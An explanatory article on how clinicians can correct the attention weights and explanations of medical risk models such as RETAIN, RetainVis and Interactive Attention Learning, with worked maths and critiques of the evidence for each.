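# Clinician feedback on the attention and explanations of medical prediction models

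## How a clinical prediction model shows its reasons and how a clinician can answer

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates a probability from a patient's data, such as the chance that the patient will develop heart failure or that a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Developers supply thousands of past records, each with its known outcome (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (parameters) until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction by looking at them. Developers therefore often add a display of reasons, such as a list of the diagnoses that raised the risk or a coloured patch on an image.

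Clinicians sometimes disagree with what the display shows. A cardiologist may see that a mole removed last spring has raised a patient's predicted risk of heart failure, and know of no reason why it should. Some systems let her enter that objection and then change the model in response. Steering, in this sense, means changing a model's behaviour using an expert's feedback instead of new outcome labels. It could make the model safer if the prediction stops depending on the mole. But the mole could also disappear from the list while the prediction still rests on the same evidence. That would arguably be worse than no correction, because the clinician would have a new reason to trust an unchanged model.

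### One patient's record

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes how a model of the same name assessed one such patient. The patient's early visits had codes for a skin disorder, a benign growth and the removal of a skin lesion. Later visits had codes for cardiac dysrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat), heart valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), followed by a diagnosis of heart failure. From the codes before that diagnosis, the model computed a heart failure risk of 0.2474, or about 25%.

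The model receives each visit as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every diagnosis, drug or procedure that a clinician entered. For the heart-failure task, Choi and colleagues used records from Sutter Health, an American health system, for 3,884 patients who developed the disease and 28,903 who did not, with 18 months of codes for each. The researchers chose this mix, in which about 12% of patients had heart failure, so 25% is roughly double the group's average and not a figure to quote to a patient.

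RETAIN turns the rows into a risk in five steps:

1. Every code has its own column of learned numbers. The model adds up the columns of the codes in visit $j$ to get a vector $v_j$.
2. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running memory, goes through the visits from latest to earliest and gives each visit a single number $\alpha_j$. These numbers are positive and add up to one.
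3. Another recurrent network gives each visit a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each position in $v_j$.
4. The model multiplies and adds: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \beta_j \odot v_j$, where $\odot$ means position by position.
5. It multiplies $c$ by a last set of weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

The $\alpha$'s and $\beta$'s are attention weights, numbers the model computes to scale how much each part of its input contributes to the prediction. The $\alpha$ of a visit scales everything in that visit, and the $\beta$ vector makes some of the visit's codes count more than others.

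Because steps 1, 4 and 5 only multiply and add (up to the final squeeze), the total splits exactly into one piece per code. The piece for code $k$ in visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, W\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k},$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the code's column from step 1 and $x_{j,k}$ is the one or zero in the record. This is the code's contribution score, the amount that it adds to or subtracts from the model's risk score. All the pieces plus $b$ give the score before the squeeze, which for this patient is about −1.11. The skin codes contributed almost nothing, and the recent heart codes contributed most.

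An attention weight and a contribution score are easy to confuse. The $\alpha$ of a visit is never negative, so it cannot show whether the visit raised or lowered the risk, and a heavily weighted visit may contain one code that raised it and another that lowered it. The contribution score is also limited, because its formula holds the attention weights fixed, while the model computes those weights from the codes. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record, the contributions of the valve disease and the dysrhythmia in the last visit shrank as well, and the risk fell to 0.2165. When they fed in the visits in reverse order, the risk fell to 9.0%. The scores therefore account exactly for the sum behind one prediction, but they do not give the effect of deleting a code or of a treatment. Choi and colleagues took the drug result to suggest that proper medication can reduce the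 patient's risk, but a model that predicts who will later receive a diagnosis cannot support that conclusion.

The decomposition did not measurably reduce accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In predicting who would develop heart failure, RETAIN scored 0.8705, an ordinary recurrent network without the decomposition scored 0.8706, and a logistic regression on code counts scored 0.7900. The evidence that RETAIN's explanations are good is much weaker, since it consists only of the one patient described above.

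Recent models still use attention-based explanations. *RASPER* (2026), which combines coded records with clinical notes, uses RETAIN for the coded part. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026), which predicts mortality in intensive care, presents each visit's attention weight as its influence. Attention-based explanations have also reached hospitals. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, which predicts death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis (AUROC 0.898) and premature birth in multiple pregnancies (0.740). Its attention mechanism recalculates the importance of each measurement over time, so creatinine, a marker of kidney function, can count for little at first and a great deal during a flare-up. The clinician sees a risk curve across visits and a searchable list of measurements, each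 with its value and an importance percentage.

In a study with 16 clinicians, AICare lowered their reported workload and raised their confidence. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them, who were right in 72.5% of cases with the system and 62.5% without it, a difference well within chance. It is a concern that confidence rose without a demonstrable gain in accuracy, though a test of eight people with five cases each per condition was very unlikely to detect a modest gain. Clinicians using AICare can search the scores, plot them and compare them with other patients' scores, but none of the four components that Zhu and colleagues describe lets them change a score.

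### Where the evidence and the explanation go wrong

The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics warns in its practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning. AUROC also doesn't show which evidence produced the ranking. The standard example comes from chest X-rays. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which shows up on the image, so a model can score well by detecting drains. The drain is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without them, even though patients without drains need the model most.

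In their own test, Pedersen and colleagues used classifiers built on a newer model trained on both images and text, and the gap was far smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. They still see signs of the shortcut in how the classifiers' confidence develops, but their drain labels are unreliable. Of five images they inspected by eye, three showed a drain but were labeled as having none.

Shortcuts cause harm under distribution shift, when the patients or images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists changes to a hospital's treatment protocol and moving the model to another site among the causes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. Shortcuts account for only part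 of these losses, since scanners and patients also differ between hospitals.

A saliency map is the usual way to show a model's reasons for a prediction about an image. It highlights the parts of the image calculated to affect the model's output most. On the X-ray of a treated patient, it might show a red glow over the drain. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Others cover patches of the image and record how the prediction changes. The two approaches can produce different maps for the same model and image, so a map always depends on the method as well as the model.

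Such a map can be judged by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what an expert would point to, and by its fidelity, which is how well it matches what drives the model's output. A map that highlights the edge of the collapsed lung is plausible. If the model depends on the drain, a map that highlights the drain has high fidelity, even though a radiologist would not want the model to rely on the drain. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) stress in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that plausibility does not guarantee fidelity, because training may produce plausible explanations for a model that still relies on a shortcut.

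Researchers usually test an explanation's fidelity by removing parts of the model's input. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) delete from hospital records the features that an explanation marks as relevant and measure how far the predicted probability drops. They do the same with the features it marks as irrelevant. If the explanation is faithful, the drop is large in the first test and almost zero in the second.

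### Four places for a correction to enter

Suppose the skin codes in the heart-failure record had carried real weight, and the cardiologist objects. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) sorts systems that accept such objections partly by how they use them. Four of the approaches it surveys are open to her.

A clinician can change the model's parameters. EluciDebug, an early email sorter in the survey, showed users how much weight each word carried towards "work" or "personal" and let them raise or lower it. This is simple when every word has its own weight. In RETAIN, the column for a skin code feeds both attention networks as well as the final sum, so shrinking it also changes the weights on everything else in the record. The change also applies to every patient, including any for whom the skin code was a real warning.

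The clinician can also indicate which inputs or image regions should matter to the prediction. This expert mark can be a mask, an outline, a record of her gaze or a yes/no label. Developers then retrain the model with an explanation loss, an extra penalty for explanations that disagree with the marks.

Developers can instead use the same marks to alter the training data. They might copy records, keep the labels, delete or scramble the skin codes so that they don't help predict the outcome in the copies, and then train the model again. With images, they can train on the marked region alone.

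She can instead correct only this prediction, by removing the skin codes from the patient's input or by adjusting the output (Teso and colleagues list the latter as post-processing). This doesn't change the model, so her correction, right or wrong, doesn't affect the next patient.

Teso and colleagues repeat an older set of design principles for such systems, including that a system should always honour feedback, make changes easy to undo and show users what effect their changes had. In medicine, honouring all feedback has risks as well as benefits, because the system will also apply wrong corrections. Being able to undo changes and see their effects is therefore much more important than it is for sorting email.

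### How an explanation loss works

The general training objective, as Dembinsky and colleagues give it, has two terms:

$$\min_f \; L_{pred}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda \, L_{exp}\big(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big).$$

The prediction loss $L_{pred}$ is large when the model's outputs $f(X)$ miss the labels $Y$. The method $\xi$ calculates an explanation, such as a saliency map, and the explanation loss $L_{exp}$ is large when this explanation differs from the expert marks $\tilde{E}$. $\lambda$ sets how much one loss counts relative to the other. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses the same two losses for text. It needs the marks only during training, so users of the finished model do not mark anything.

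*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes an early version. It marks each input that should not matter with a one and penalizes the squared gradient at those inputs. The gradient is the rate at which the log of the model's output changes as the input changes. The method shrinks gradients for irrelevant inputs but does not enlarge them for relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

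When $\lambda$ is zero, the model trains as usual. When $\lambda$ is small, the prediction loss dominates, and the model keeps a shortcut that lowers that loss. When $\lambda$ is very large, the labels have little effect on training, and Ross and colleagues found that their model then did no better than random guessing. They advise raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal in size, and report that being off by a factor of ten does little harm.

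The more familiar method is to pick the $\lambda$ that gives the best accuracy on held-back data, but one of their experiments suggests that this can fail badly here. They put a grey square in a corner of images of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Penalising the network for relying on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. If $\lambda$ had been chosen using held-back images with the same telltale squares, the best accuracy would have come from no penalty at all. A hospital that checks its model on patients from its own wards has much the same problem.

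Ross and colleagues also state the method's assumption that, if explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour. This condition may not hold, because the penalty acts on whatever $\xi$ calculates, and a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. A model's output can barely change when the drain's pixels become slightly brighter or darker, yet shift a great deal when the whole drain disappears. Training can then satisfy the penalty while the model still relies on the drain.

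### What would count as a real correction

After a system accepts a clinician's correction, the model may use different evidence or only display a different explanation. Three measurements can help tell which has happened, though some are more informative than others.

According to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers report agreement with expert marks more often than any other measure. Training with an explanation loss directly rewards this agreement, so a rise in it afterwards is close to guaranteed and is not conclusive on its own.

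Removing the suspect feature is a more informative test. If a correction has worked, hiding the drain should barely change the prediction. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained models on whole chest X-rays and then hid parts of the test images. For all five conditions they studied, the models did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images with only the lungs left. Some of this difference has innocent explanations, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and the cut-out images look unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers kept a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if the models mainly used the lungs.

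Accuracy under distribution shift comes closest to measuring safety, because it counts errors on patients for whom a shortcut fails, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain. It does not by itself show why a model improved. It can also rise while accuracy on familiar data falls. As Dembinsky and colleagues note, using a shortcut improves scores on data that still contain it, so a model that no longer depends on drains may well score lower on its own hospital's old X-rays.

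## Raising and lowering a medical code's contribution in RetainVis

RETAIN can show a cardiologist that a removed mole added to a patient's heart failure score, but it doesn't let her change that contribution. *RetainVis* (2018) describes a tool that does. Medical experts, AI researchers and visualization researchers designed it together around RetainEX, a modified version of RETAIN. A user who thinks a code counts for too much or too little can select it and request a lower or higher contribution score. The tool then retrains part of the model.

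The records come from South Korea's Health Insurance Review & Assessment Service. Each visit contains some of 1,400 possible codes: 500 for treatments, 268 for diagnoses and 632 for prescriptions. To predict heart failure, the developers used records from 63,030 patients, with ten patients without the disease for every one with it. They trained another model to predict cataracts.

A user begins with a map of all the patients, narrows it to a group, and opens one record, where each code's height shows its contribution score. In an editing window, she can add or delete codes, move a visit to another date, or ask for a code's contribution to change. Only the last of these edits alters the model and can affect other patients.

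### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

On the Korean heart failure records, RetainEX reached an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.905 for RETAIN and 0.906 for an ordinary recurrent network. The developers measured this large gain before anyone had corrected the model, so feedback did not contribute to it.

Structural changes account for about 0.041 of the 0.049 gained, since a version of RetainEX without dates scored 0.946. The time between visits accounts for the other 0.008. The developers credit the structural part to a second table of code columns (an embedding matrix), added to make steering possible. This is plausible but not certain, because RetainEX also reads the visits both forwards and backwards, while RETAIN reads them only backwards, and the comparison doesn't separate the two changes. For cataracts the gain was smaller, from 0.959 to 0.975, and the dates added nothing to AUROC.

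RetainEX's advantage over RETAIN looks less dependable on other data. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling*, tested both models on MIMIC-IV, a large database of US hospital records. For heart failure, RetainEX scored 0.874 and RETAIN 0.870, a difference within the reported margins. RetainEX did better on five of the other eight diseases, including hypertension (0.919 against 0.886), and worse on three, including gastroesophageal reflux (0.793 against 0.834). Their one-line description of RetainEX doesn't match the original design very well, so they may have tested a somewhat different model. Even so, a hospital that chooses RetainEX because it is steerable may not also gain five points of AUROC.

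### From a request to a changed model

RETAIN uses one matrix, so changing a code's column also shifts the attention weights. RetainEX avoids this by using two. $W^a$ feeds the attention networks, together with the time since the previous visit, and $W^b$ supplies the numbers that the model adds up. The extra matrix matters more for adjusting a code's contribution than for accuracy.

A correction then works as follows:

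1. The model computes the contribution of each code $c$ in each visit $t$:

$$s_{t,c} = \alpha_t \, w_{out} \cdot \left(W^b[:,c] \odot \beta_t\right)$$

This is RETAIN's formula with $W^b$ in place of its single matrix and $w_{out}$ as the last set of weights.

2. The user picks the codes whose contributions should rise and those whose contributions should fall. The tool adds up the current contributions of each group, giving $s_{pos}$ and $s_{neg}$.

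3. The tool computes a retraining loss, which gets smaller as $s_{pos}$ rises and $s_{neg}$ falls:

$$L_{retrain} = e^{-s_{pos} + s_{neg}}$$

4. It takes a small number of gradient steps, for example ten, each of which shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. It changes only $W^b$ and leaves everything else in the model alone.

The attention weights therefore do not change for any patient. If a clinician raises the contribution of a code in a visit with a low attention weight, the code counts for more wherever it occurs, but the visit's weight stays low.

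RetainEX does better than a system that only redraws its explanation, because the model adds up the contributions to get the risk, so changing one changes the prediction. The correction can be incomplete, though. Suppose the cardiologist lowers the mole's contribution to zero. The code still has its column in $W^a$, so it still influences the attention weights, which scale the contributions of the heart codes. The two heart drugs that Choi and colleagues added to a record had this kind of indirect effect. The predicted risk could therefore still depend on the mole even when the list shows its contribution as zero. She could check by deleting the code in the editing window and seeing whether the risk changes.

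The retraining loss includes no outcome labels or data from other patients, so it doesn't penalize a correction that makes predictions worse elsewhere. It also has no target value for the selected contribution. The loss keeps falling as long as the contribution moves in the requested direction, and retraining stops only when the steps run out. The clinician chooses whether to raise or lower the contribution, but the number and size of the steps determine how much it changes.

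A clinician who sees a mole removal raising the predicted risk of heart failure wants its contribution to be zero. The explanation loss of Ross and colleagues pushes the influence of an irrelevant input towards zero and no further. The RetainEX loss does not stop at zero, so if the steps are large or numerous enough, asking for less contribution can turn a code that raised the risk into one that lowers it. The mole removal would then appear to protect against heart failure, which is just as wrong.

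### How one patient's edit reaches other patients

All patients with a given code share that code's column in $W^b$. For example, suppose $w_{out} = (1, 1)$ and the column for hypertension is also $(1, 1)$. In patient A's record, the visit with the hypertension code has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = (0.4, 0.2)$, so the code contributes $0.5 \times (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.300$. A clinician thinks this contribution is too low and asks for a higher one.

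The loss is $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.741$. With a step size of 1, one gradient step adds $0.741 \times 0.5 \times (0.4, 0.2)$ to the column, or about $(0.148, 0.074)$. The new column is $(1.148, 1.074)$, and A's contribution rises to about 0.337.

Patient B has the same code, in a visit with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = (0.6, 0.3)$. Although nobody has looked at B's record, the code's contribution for B rises from 0.720 to 0.809. This gain of 0.089 is 2.4 times the gain for the patient whose prediction the clinician was trying to correct.

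The edit can lower some patients' scores, because a negative number in $\beta$ reverses the edit's effect at that position. Patient C has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = (-0.6, 0.3)$, so hypertension already lowers C's score a little, and the edit makes it lower the score further.

| Patient | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Before | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (edited) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.300 | 0.337 | 0.619 |
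| B | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.720 | 0.809 | 1.487 |
| C | 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.240 | −0.293 | −0.700 |

If all three patients started with a predicted risk of 20%, ten steps would take A to about 26%, B to 35% and C down to 14%. A step size of 1 makes the arithmetic easy but is much larger than the small steps that the developers recommend, so real shifts should be smaller. The proportions between patients don't depend on the step size, however. When the clinician edits one code in one visit, the change for another patient with that code in one visit, relative to the change for the edited patient, is

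$$\frac{\Delta s'}{\Delta s} = \frac{\alpha' \sum_i w_i^2 \, \beta_i \, \beta'_i}{\alpha \sum_i w_i^2 \, \beta_i^2},$$

where the primes mark the other patient's attention weights and $w_i$ is the $i$-th number in $w_{out}$. Smaller steps shrink the effect on everyone equally. They can't confine it to patient A.

Each code has its own column, so changing hypertension's contribution doesn't affect patients without hypertension in their record. That limit may be reassuring for a rare code, but it isn't much of a limit for hypertension, the most frequent accompanying diagnosis among the Korean heart failure patients.

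If hypertension deserves more weight in every patient, the clinician's edit should affect B too. But if she was reacting to something particular about A, she has altered B's prediction for a reason that doesn't apply to B. The editing window shows new predictions and contribution scores for the record she is editing, where she would be least likely to notice that the edit doesn't suit other patients.

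### A missed patient, corrected with the outcome known

The RetainVis paper illustrates steering with Jane, a fictitious analyst with medical expertise who uses the tool on real data. She loads the records of 5,730 patients diagnosed with heart failure in the second half of a year and looks for those the model missed. The worst miss is a patient with a predicted risk of 0.076.

This patient's record has the codes Jane expects in heart failure, such as hypertension, aspirin and a bilirubin test. It also has injuries to the head, leg and body on 20 May, painkillers at the next two visits, and two diagnoses of arthrosis (a joint disease). Jane suspects the injuries distorted the model's prediction. She deletes them along with the related drugs, moves the visits of late June closer together, and sets the tool to raise the contributions of hypertension, bilirubin, aspirin and ischaemic heart disease.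 The predicted risk rises to 0.600, with hypertension as the largest contributor.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise comes from steering, because Jane read the new prediction only after changing the codes, the dates and the model. Deleting codes and moving dates both alter the attention weights, which retraining cannot do, so the edits to the record could have produced much of the increase. The total rise from 0.076 to 0.600 is large, at about 2.9 on the log-odds scale, where contributions add up. Hypertension contributes 0.53 on average in these patients. Running the retrained model on the original record would have separated the effects. It would also have been more relevant to practice, because the injuries did happen and the 0.600 is a prediction for a history the patient doesn't have.

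A deeper problem with the example is that Jane knew everyone on her screen had heart failure, so any increase in the risk score was an improvement. The retraining loss raises the contributions of the selected codes whether or not the medical reasoning is sound. If she had picked four irrelevant codes from the same record, the tool would have raised the score too. The example therefore provides little evidence that good advice helps.

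But a clinician with a patient in front of her who has hypertension, takes aspirin and gets a score of 0.076 doesn't know whether the model has missed a case or the patient is one of the many people with those codes who never develop heart failure. In the developers' data, ten out of eleven patients did not have heart failure. If she raises hypertension's contribution whenever a low score surprises her, she may catch a few more cases but cause many false alarms. The case study doesn't report how Jane's edit affected the scores of patients without heart failure.

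Steering is meant to use an expert's knowledge where outcome labels are missing, so knowing the outcome also removes much of the reason for it. Once the label exists, ordinary training can use it. The model may well have already learned from the patient Jane corrected. With one case for every ten controls, 63,030 patients include exactly 5,730 cases, which is the number she loaded.

Jane also came across a code that would have made a better test of steering. In one group of 230 patients with very high scores, a leading contributor was a diagnosis from Sasang medicine, a traditional Korean system that sorts people into four constitutional types. She noted it as a hypothesis to look into later. Some research has examined Sasang types and heart disease, so the code may carry real information. But it may equally reflect who visits which kind of doctor in Korea, which would make it a shortcut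 that fails in countries whose records lack the code. Lowering its contribution and then testing the model on patients outside Korea would have shown whether steering can make a model safer.

A shortcut can also seem to make medical sense. Bisoprolol, a heart drug, had the highest average contribution per occurrence of any prescription, at 0.523, and the developers take scores like this as a sign that the model has found factors associated with heart failure. But doctors prescribe bisoprolol for heart failure as well as for high blood pressure, so the model may partly be detecting that a doctor already suspects heart failure. That would make it less useful for finding patients whose disease nobody suspects. An expert who judges codes by whether they are associated with heart failure would leave bisoprolol's contribution unchanged or raise it.

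### Two corrected patients and a gain of 0.002

In a small experiment, the developers also tested how correcting the model for two patients affected its predictions for others. The model had missed the disease in one patient and wrongly flagged it in the other. Medical experts helped identify the codes that counted for too much or too little, and the developers retrained the model accordingly. Both predictions improved, and the model's score on a separate test set rose from 0.812 to 0.814. The developers conclude that a user can teach the model domain knowledge without supplying more training data.

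Versions of the text differ on what the figure measures. One gives it as average precision, which summarises how many of the patients a model flags really have the condition, across all possible cut-offs. Another refers to the "scores of a test dataset". If that means the average predicted risk, a rise would show only that the model was predicting higher risk. Average precision is the more likely reading, because an average risk above 80% would be strange in a test set where most patients are healthy, and RetainEX's average precision for heart failure was 0.818 in the main comparison. But on that reading the improvement looks even smaller, since the corrected model's 0.814 is below the 0.818 that the developers had already reported for an uncorrected model.

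Even if the figure is average precision, a change of 0.002 in a single trial could easily be chance, and the developers give no margin of error. A convincing experiment would repeat the procedure with many pairs of patients, compare the experts' choices with randomly chosen codes, and have the experts state their objections before learning the outcomes. In this trial, the outcomes determined which two patients the experts looked at and whether each score had to rise or fall, so the labels influenced the correction even though the retraining loss does not include them.

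The developers add that retraining did not affect how the model computes attention for other patients. This is true by design, and would also be true of a harmful correction. Safety depends on other patients' contributions and predictions, which do change, as patients B and C show.

The public code for *RetainVis* includes the model and its training procedure, but the Korean records are not publicly available, so anyone repeating the experiment would need other data. The developers acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the tool's features help users solve problems, and they planned a long-term study with health professionals. Such limited evidence may be common in the field. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) surveyed visual tools meant to bring expert knowledge into machine learning and found potential gaps in how far their claims generalise.

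### Two experts on the burden of checking

Two medical experts who commented on RetainVis doubted that clinicians would want this much detail. One thought it unlikely that they would benefit much from complex information from a machine. He explained that a predicted risk and a contribution score for every code give doctors more to look at and verify, which could slow a decision down instead of helping it. The other found some of the charts unintuitive and hard to read at first sight. The developers admit that this feedback contradicted their belief that more information would lead to more precise diagnoses.

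Both experts preferred a tool that works more like a colleague, one that highlights a few points worth discussing in a complicated record and provides justification on request. Years later, Zhu and colleagues heard a related complaint in pilot deployments of AICare. Clinicians did not rely on abstract feature weights and wanted to check the model's logic against the patient's history.

Steering adds to this burden. Beyond deciding whether a contribution score makes sense, a doctor who wants to correct it responsibly has to decide whether her objection holds for other patients with the same code, most of whom she has never met. The developers responded by suggesting a full version of the tool for researchers, who would explore records and try out changes, and a simpler assistant for clinicians that highlights significant or unusual events. The simpler version may well suit clinicians better,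 but it leaves open who would supply the medical corrections.

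## Physicians marking which measurements deserve attention

The experts who commented on RetainVis objected to having so much to check. *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2020), published two years after RetainVis, describes an approach called Interactive Attention Learning, in which physicians mark each of a risk model's attention weights "attend", "not attend" or "I don't know". The system selects a few hundred patients for review and puts the measurements that most need checking first.

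The underlying model is RETAIN, applied to yearly check-ups instead of diagnosis codes. Heo and colleagues give each visit's $\beta$ vector one position per measurement, so the screen can show a weight beside each one, such as blood pressure or cholesterol. They treat each position as representing one measurement, which is exactly right only if the learned matrix that produces the model's inputs doesn't mix measurements.

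Unlike RetainVis, which leaves the attention weights alone and changes the numbers they multiply, Interactive Attention Learning changes the weights. It freezes the main network, which predicts risk from the weighted measurements, and changes only the attention generator, which computes the weights. Because the generator works from each patient's own record, a correction can raise the weight on smoking a lot for one patient and hardly at all for another. However, an "attend" mark doesn't specify whether smoking should raise or lower the predicted risk. The frozen network determines that, and if it has learned the wrong direction, more attention makes the error larger.

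A successful correction changes the prediction as well as the display, since a measurement with a weight of zero drops out of the weighted sum. However, that measurement can still shift the weights on everything else, as the mole could in RetainEX.

### From a mark to a new attention weight

The obvious way to use the marks is to retrain the attention generator until its weights match them. With only a few hundred marked patients, a network can easily fit those patients and get worse on the rest (overfitting). Heo and colleagues instead supply the marks as an extra input, using what they call a Neural Attention Process:

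1. A recurrent network encodes the marks for each reviewed patient $k$ as a vector $r_k^{(t)}$ for each yearly visit $t$.
2. The model averages these vectors over all reviewed patients to get a summary $\bar r^{(t)}$.
3. The summary sets the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the model draws a latent variable, $z^{(t)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(\bar r^{(t)}), \sigma^2(\bar r^{(t)})\big)$.
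4. The attention generator receives $z^{(t)}$ alongside its usual input and computes the weights for whichever patient the model is assessing.

During training, the developers give the generator random subsets of the marked patients so that it learns to respond to many different summaries. After training, a new mark changes the average, and one pass through the network produces new attention weights without changing any parameters.

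The marks are averaged into one summary for all patients, so marks on a 30-year-old help set the weights for an 80-year-old. With 400 reviewed patients, each contributes only 1/400 of the summary. If a physician spots a serious mistake in one record, her marks may barely change that patient's prediction unless other reviewed patients have similar marks.

In practice, the developers still did some retraining. The first author released the code for *Cost-Effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Processes* under the name jayheo, with instructions that include a retraining script for later rounds. For heart failure, each round took about 9 seconds, compared with 31 to 47 seconds for two methods that retrain the generator in the ordinary way. Any of these times would be short enough for a physician who reviews records in batches.

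### Which patients and measurements to review

A patient with 34 variables at four check-ups has 136 attention weights, and the 245,000 patients in the study have over 33 million, so the system has to choose which ones to show physicians. Choosing cases for an expert is called active learning. The expert usually supplies a missing label, as in the long Covid risk model in *Active Learning for Forecasting Severity among Patients with Post Acute Sequelae* (2025). In the check-up study, the labels already exist, and the physician marks which measurements deserve attention.

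Heo and colleagues tried three scores for ranking what to review:

- The uncertainty score comes from running the model several times with different random draws. If a patient's predicted risk varies a lot between runs, that patient moves up the list, and a measurement whose attention weight varies a lot moves up within the record.
- The influence function estimates how the error on a validation patient would change if a training patient had been left out, without actually retraining the model. For a training patient $u$ and a validation patient $v$, it is $\mathcal{I}(u, v) = -\nabla L(v)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(u)$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of each patient's loss and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. A high value means that $u$ makes the prediction for $v$ worse. A similar calculation, which changes one value in the record, ranks measurements.
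- The counterfactual score applies only to measurements. It is the predicted risk minus the risk after setting one attention weight to zero, with all the other weights held fixed.

The developers describe the counterfactual score as the most direct measure of a measurement's negative impact, but its formula does not include the outcome. The score ranks measurements by how much they change the prediction, whether the model uses them well or badly. This ranking is still a sensible way to save physicians time.

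The influence function does use outcomes, but it may give physicians an odd selection of patients. It starts from the validation patients with the highest loss. If a disease is rare, nearly all of these are missed cases, because a model that predicts 2% has a loss of 3.9 on a patient who falls ill and 0.02 on one who stays well. The physicians then review the records that most affect the model's predictions for patients for whom the usual evidence was misleading, and their marks go into a summary that the model uses for everyone.

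Heo and colleagues chose uncertainty for selecting patients and the counterfactual score for selecting measurements, partly because this avoids the computationally heavy calculation of $H$. The differences in accuracy were too small to rank the scores. For example, when they selected patients by influence, heart failure AUROC was 0.659 with the counterfactual score for measurements, 0.656 with uncertainty and 0.651 with influence, and the reported spreads were 0.01 to 0.02.

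The time saving is clearer. For heart failure, annotators took about 145 seconds on average when the tool ordered the measurements by uncertainty and 189 seconds when it didn't. The savings for the other two diseases were similar, at about a quarter. If these are times per patient, annotating 400 patients would take about 16 hours with the ordering. That is feasible for a hospital, though the shorter times don't necessarily mean that annotators reviewed the measurements more carefully.

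### Accuracy at one hospital

The records came from outpatient check-ups at one major hospital between 2009 and 2012. The task was to predict whether a patient would develop heart failure, a cerebral infarction (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) or cardiovascular disease in the following year. Heo and colleagues used 70% of the records for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Annotators marked 100 patients in each of four rounds.

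| Method | Patients reviewed | Heart failure | Cerebral infarction | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | none | 0.607 ± 0.01 | 0.639 ± 0.02 | 0.602 ± 0.02 |
| Random-UA | random | 0.623 ± 0.03 | 0.649 ± 0.01 | 0.611 ± 0.02 |
| AILA | selected | 0.636 ± 0.03 | 0.660 ± 0.03 | 0.619 ± 0.02 |
| Random-NAP | random | 0.641 ± 0.01 | 0.667 ± 0.02 | 0.628 ± 0.01 |
| Full system | selected | 0.661 ± 0.02 | 0.689 ± 0.03 | 0.637 ± 0.02 |

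Random-UA is an earlier attention model by some of the same researchers, retrained on marks for randomly chosen patients. Random-NAP is the Neural Attention Process with randomly chosen patients. AILA was originally an assistant for labelling documents. The modified version tested here retrains the attention generator with a penalty that grows as a weight moves away from 1 for measurements marked "attend" or from 0 for those marked "not attend". This penalty is an explanation loss, with the attention weights as the explanation.

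The full system gained 0.054, 0.050 and 0.035 over RETAIN. These gains are useful, but RETAIN's scores were low, and even 0.661 is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. All the comparison models also use attention, so it is unclear whether a simple logistic regression on the same 34 variables would have done as well.

Random-NAP already achieved more than half of each gain over RETAIN. Selecting the patients added another 0.020, 0.022 and 0.009, amounts close to the reported spreads. Heo and colleagues call the advantage significant, but the main text includes neither a statistical test nor the number of runs behind each spread. However, the full system came first for all three diseases and on the study's two non-medical tasks, judging squat posture and forecasting house prices, which is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

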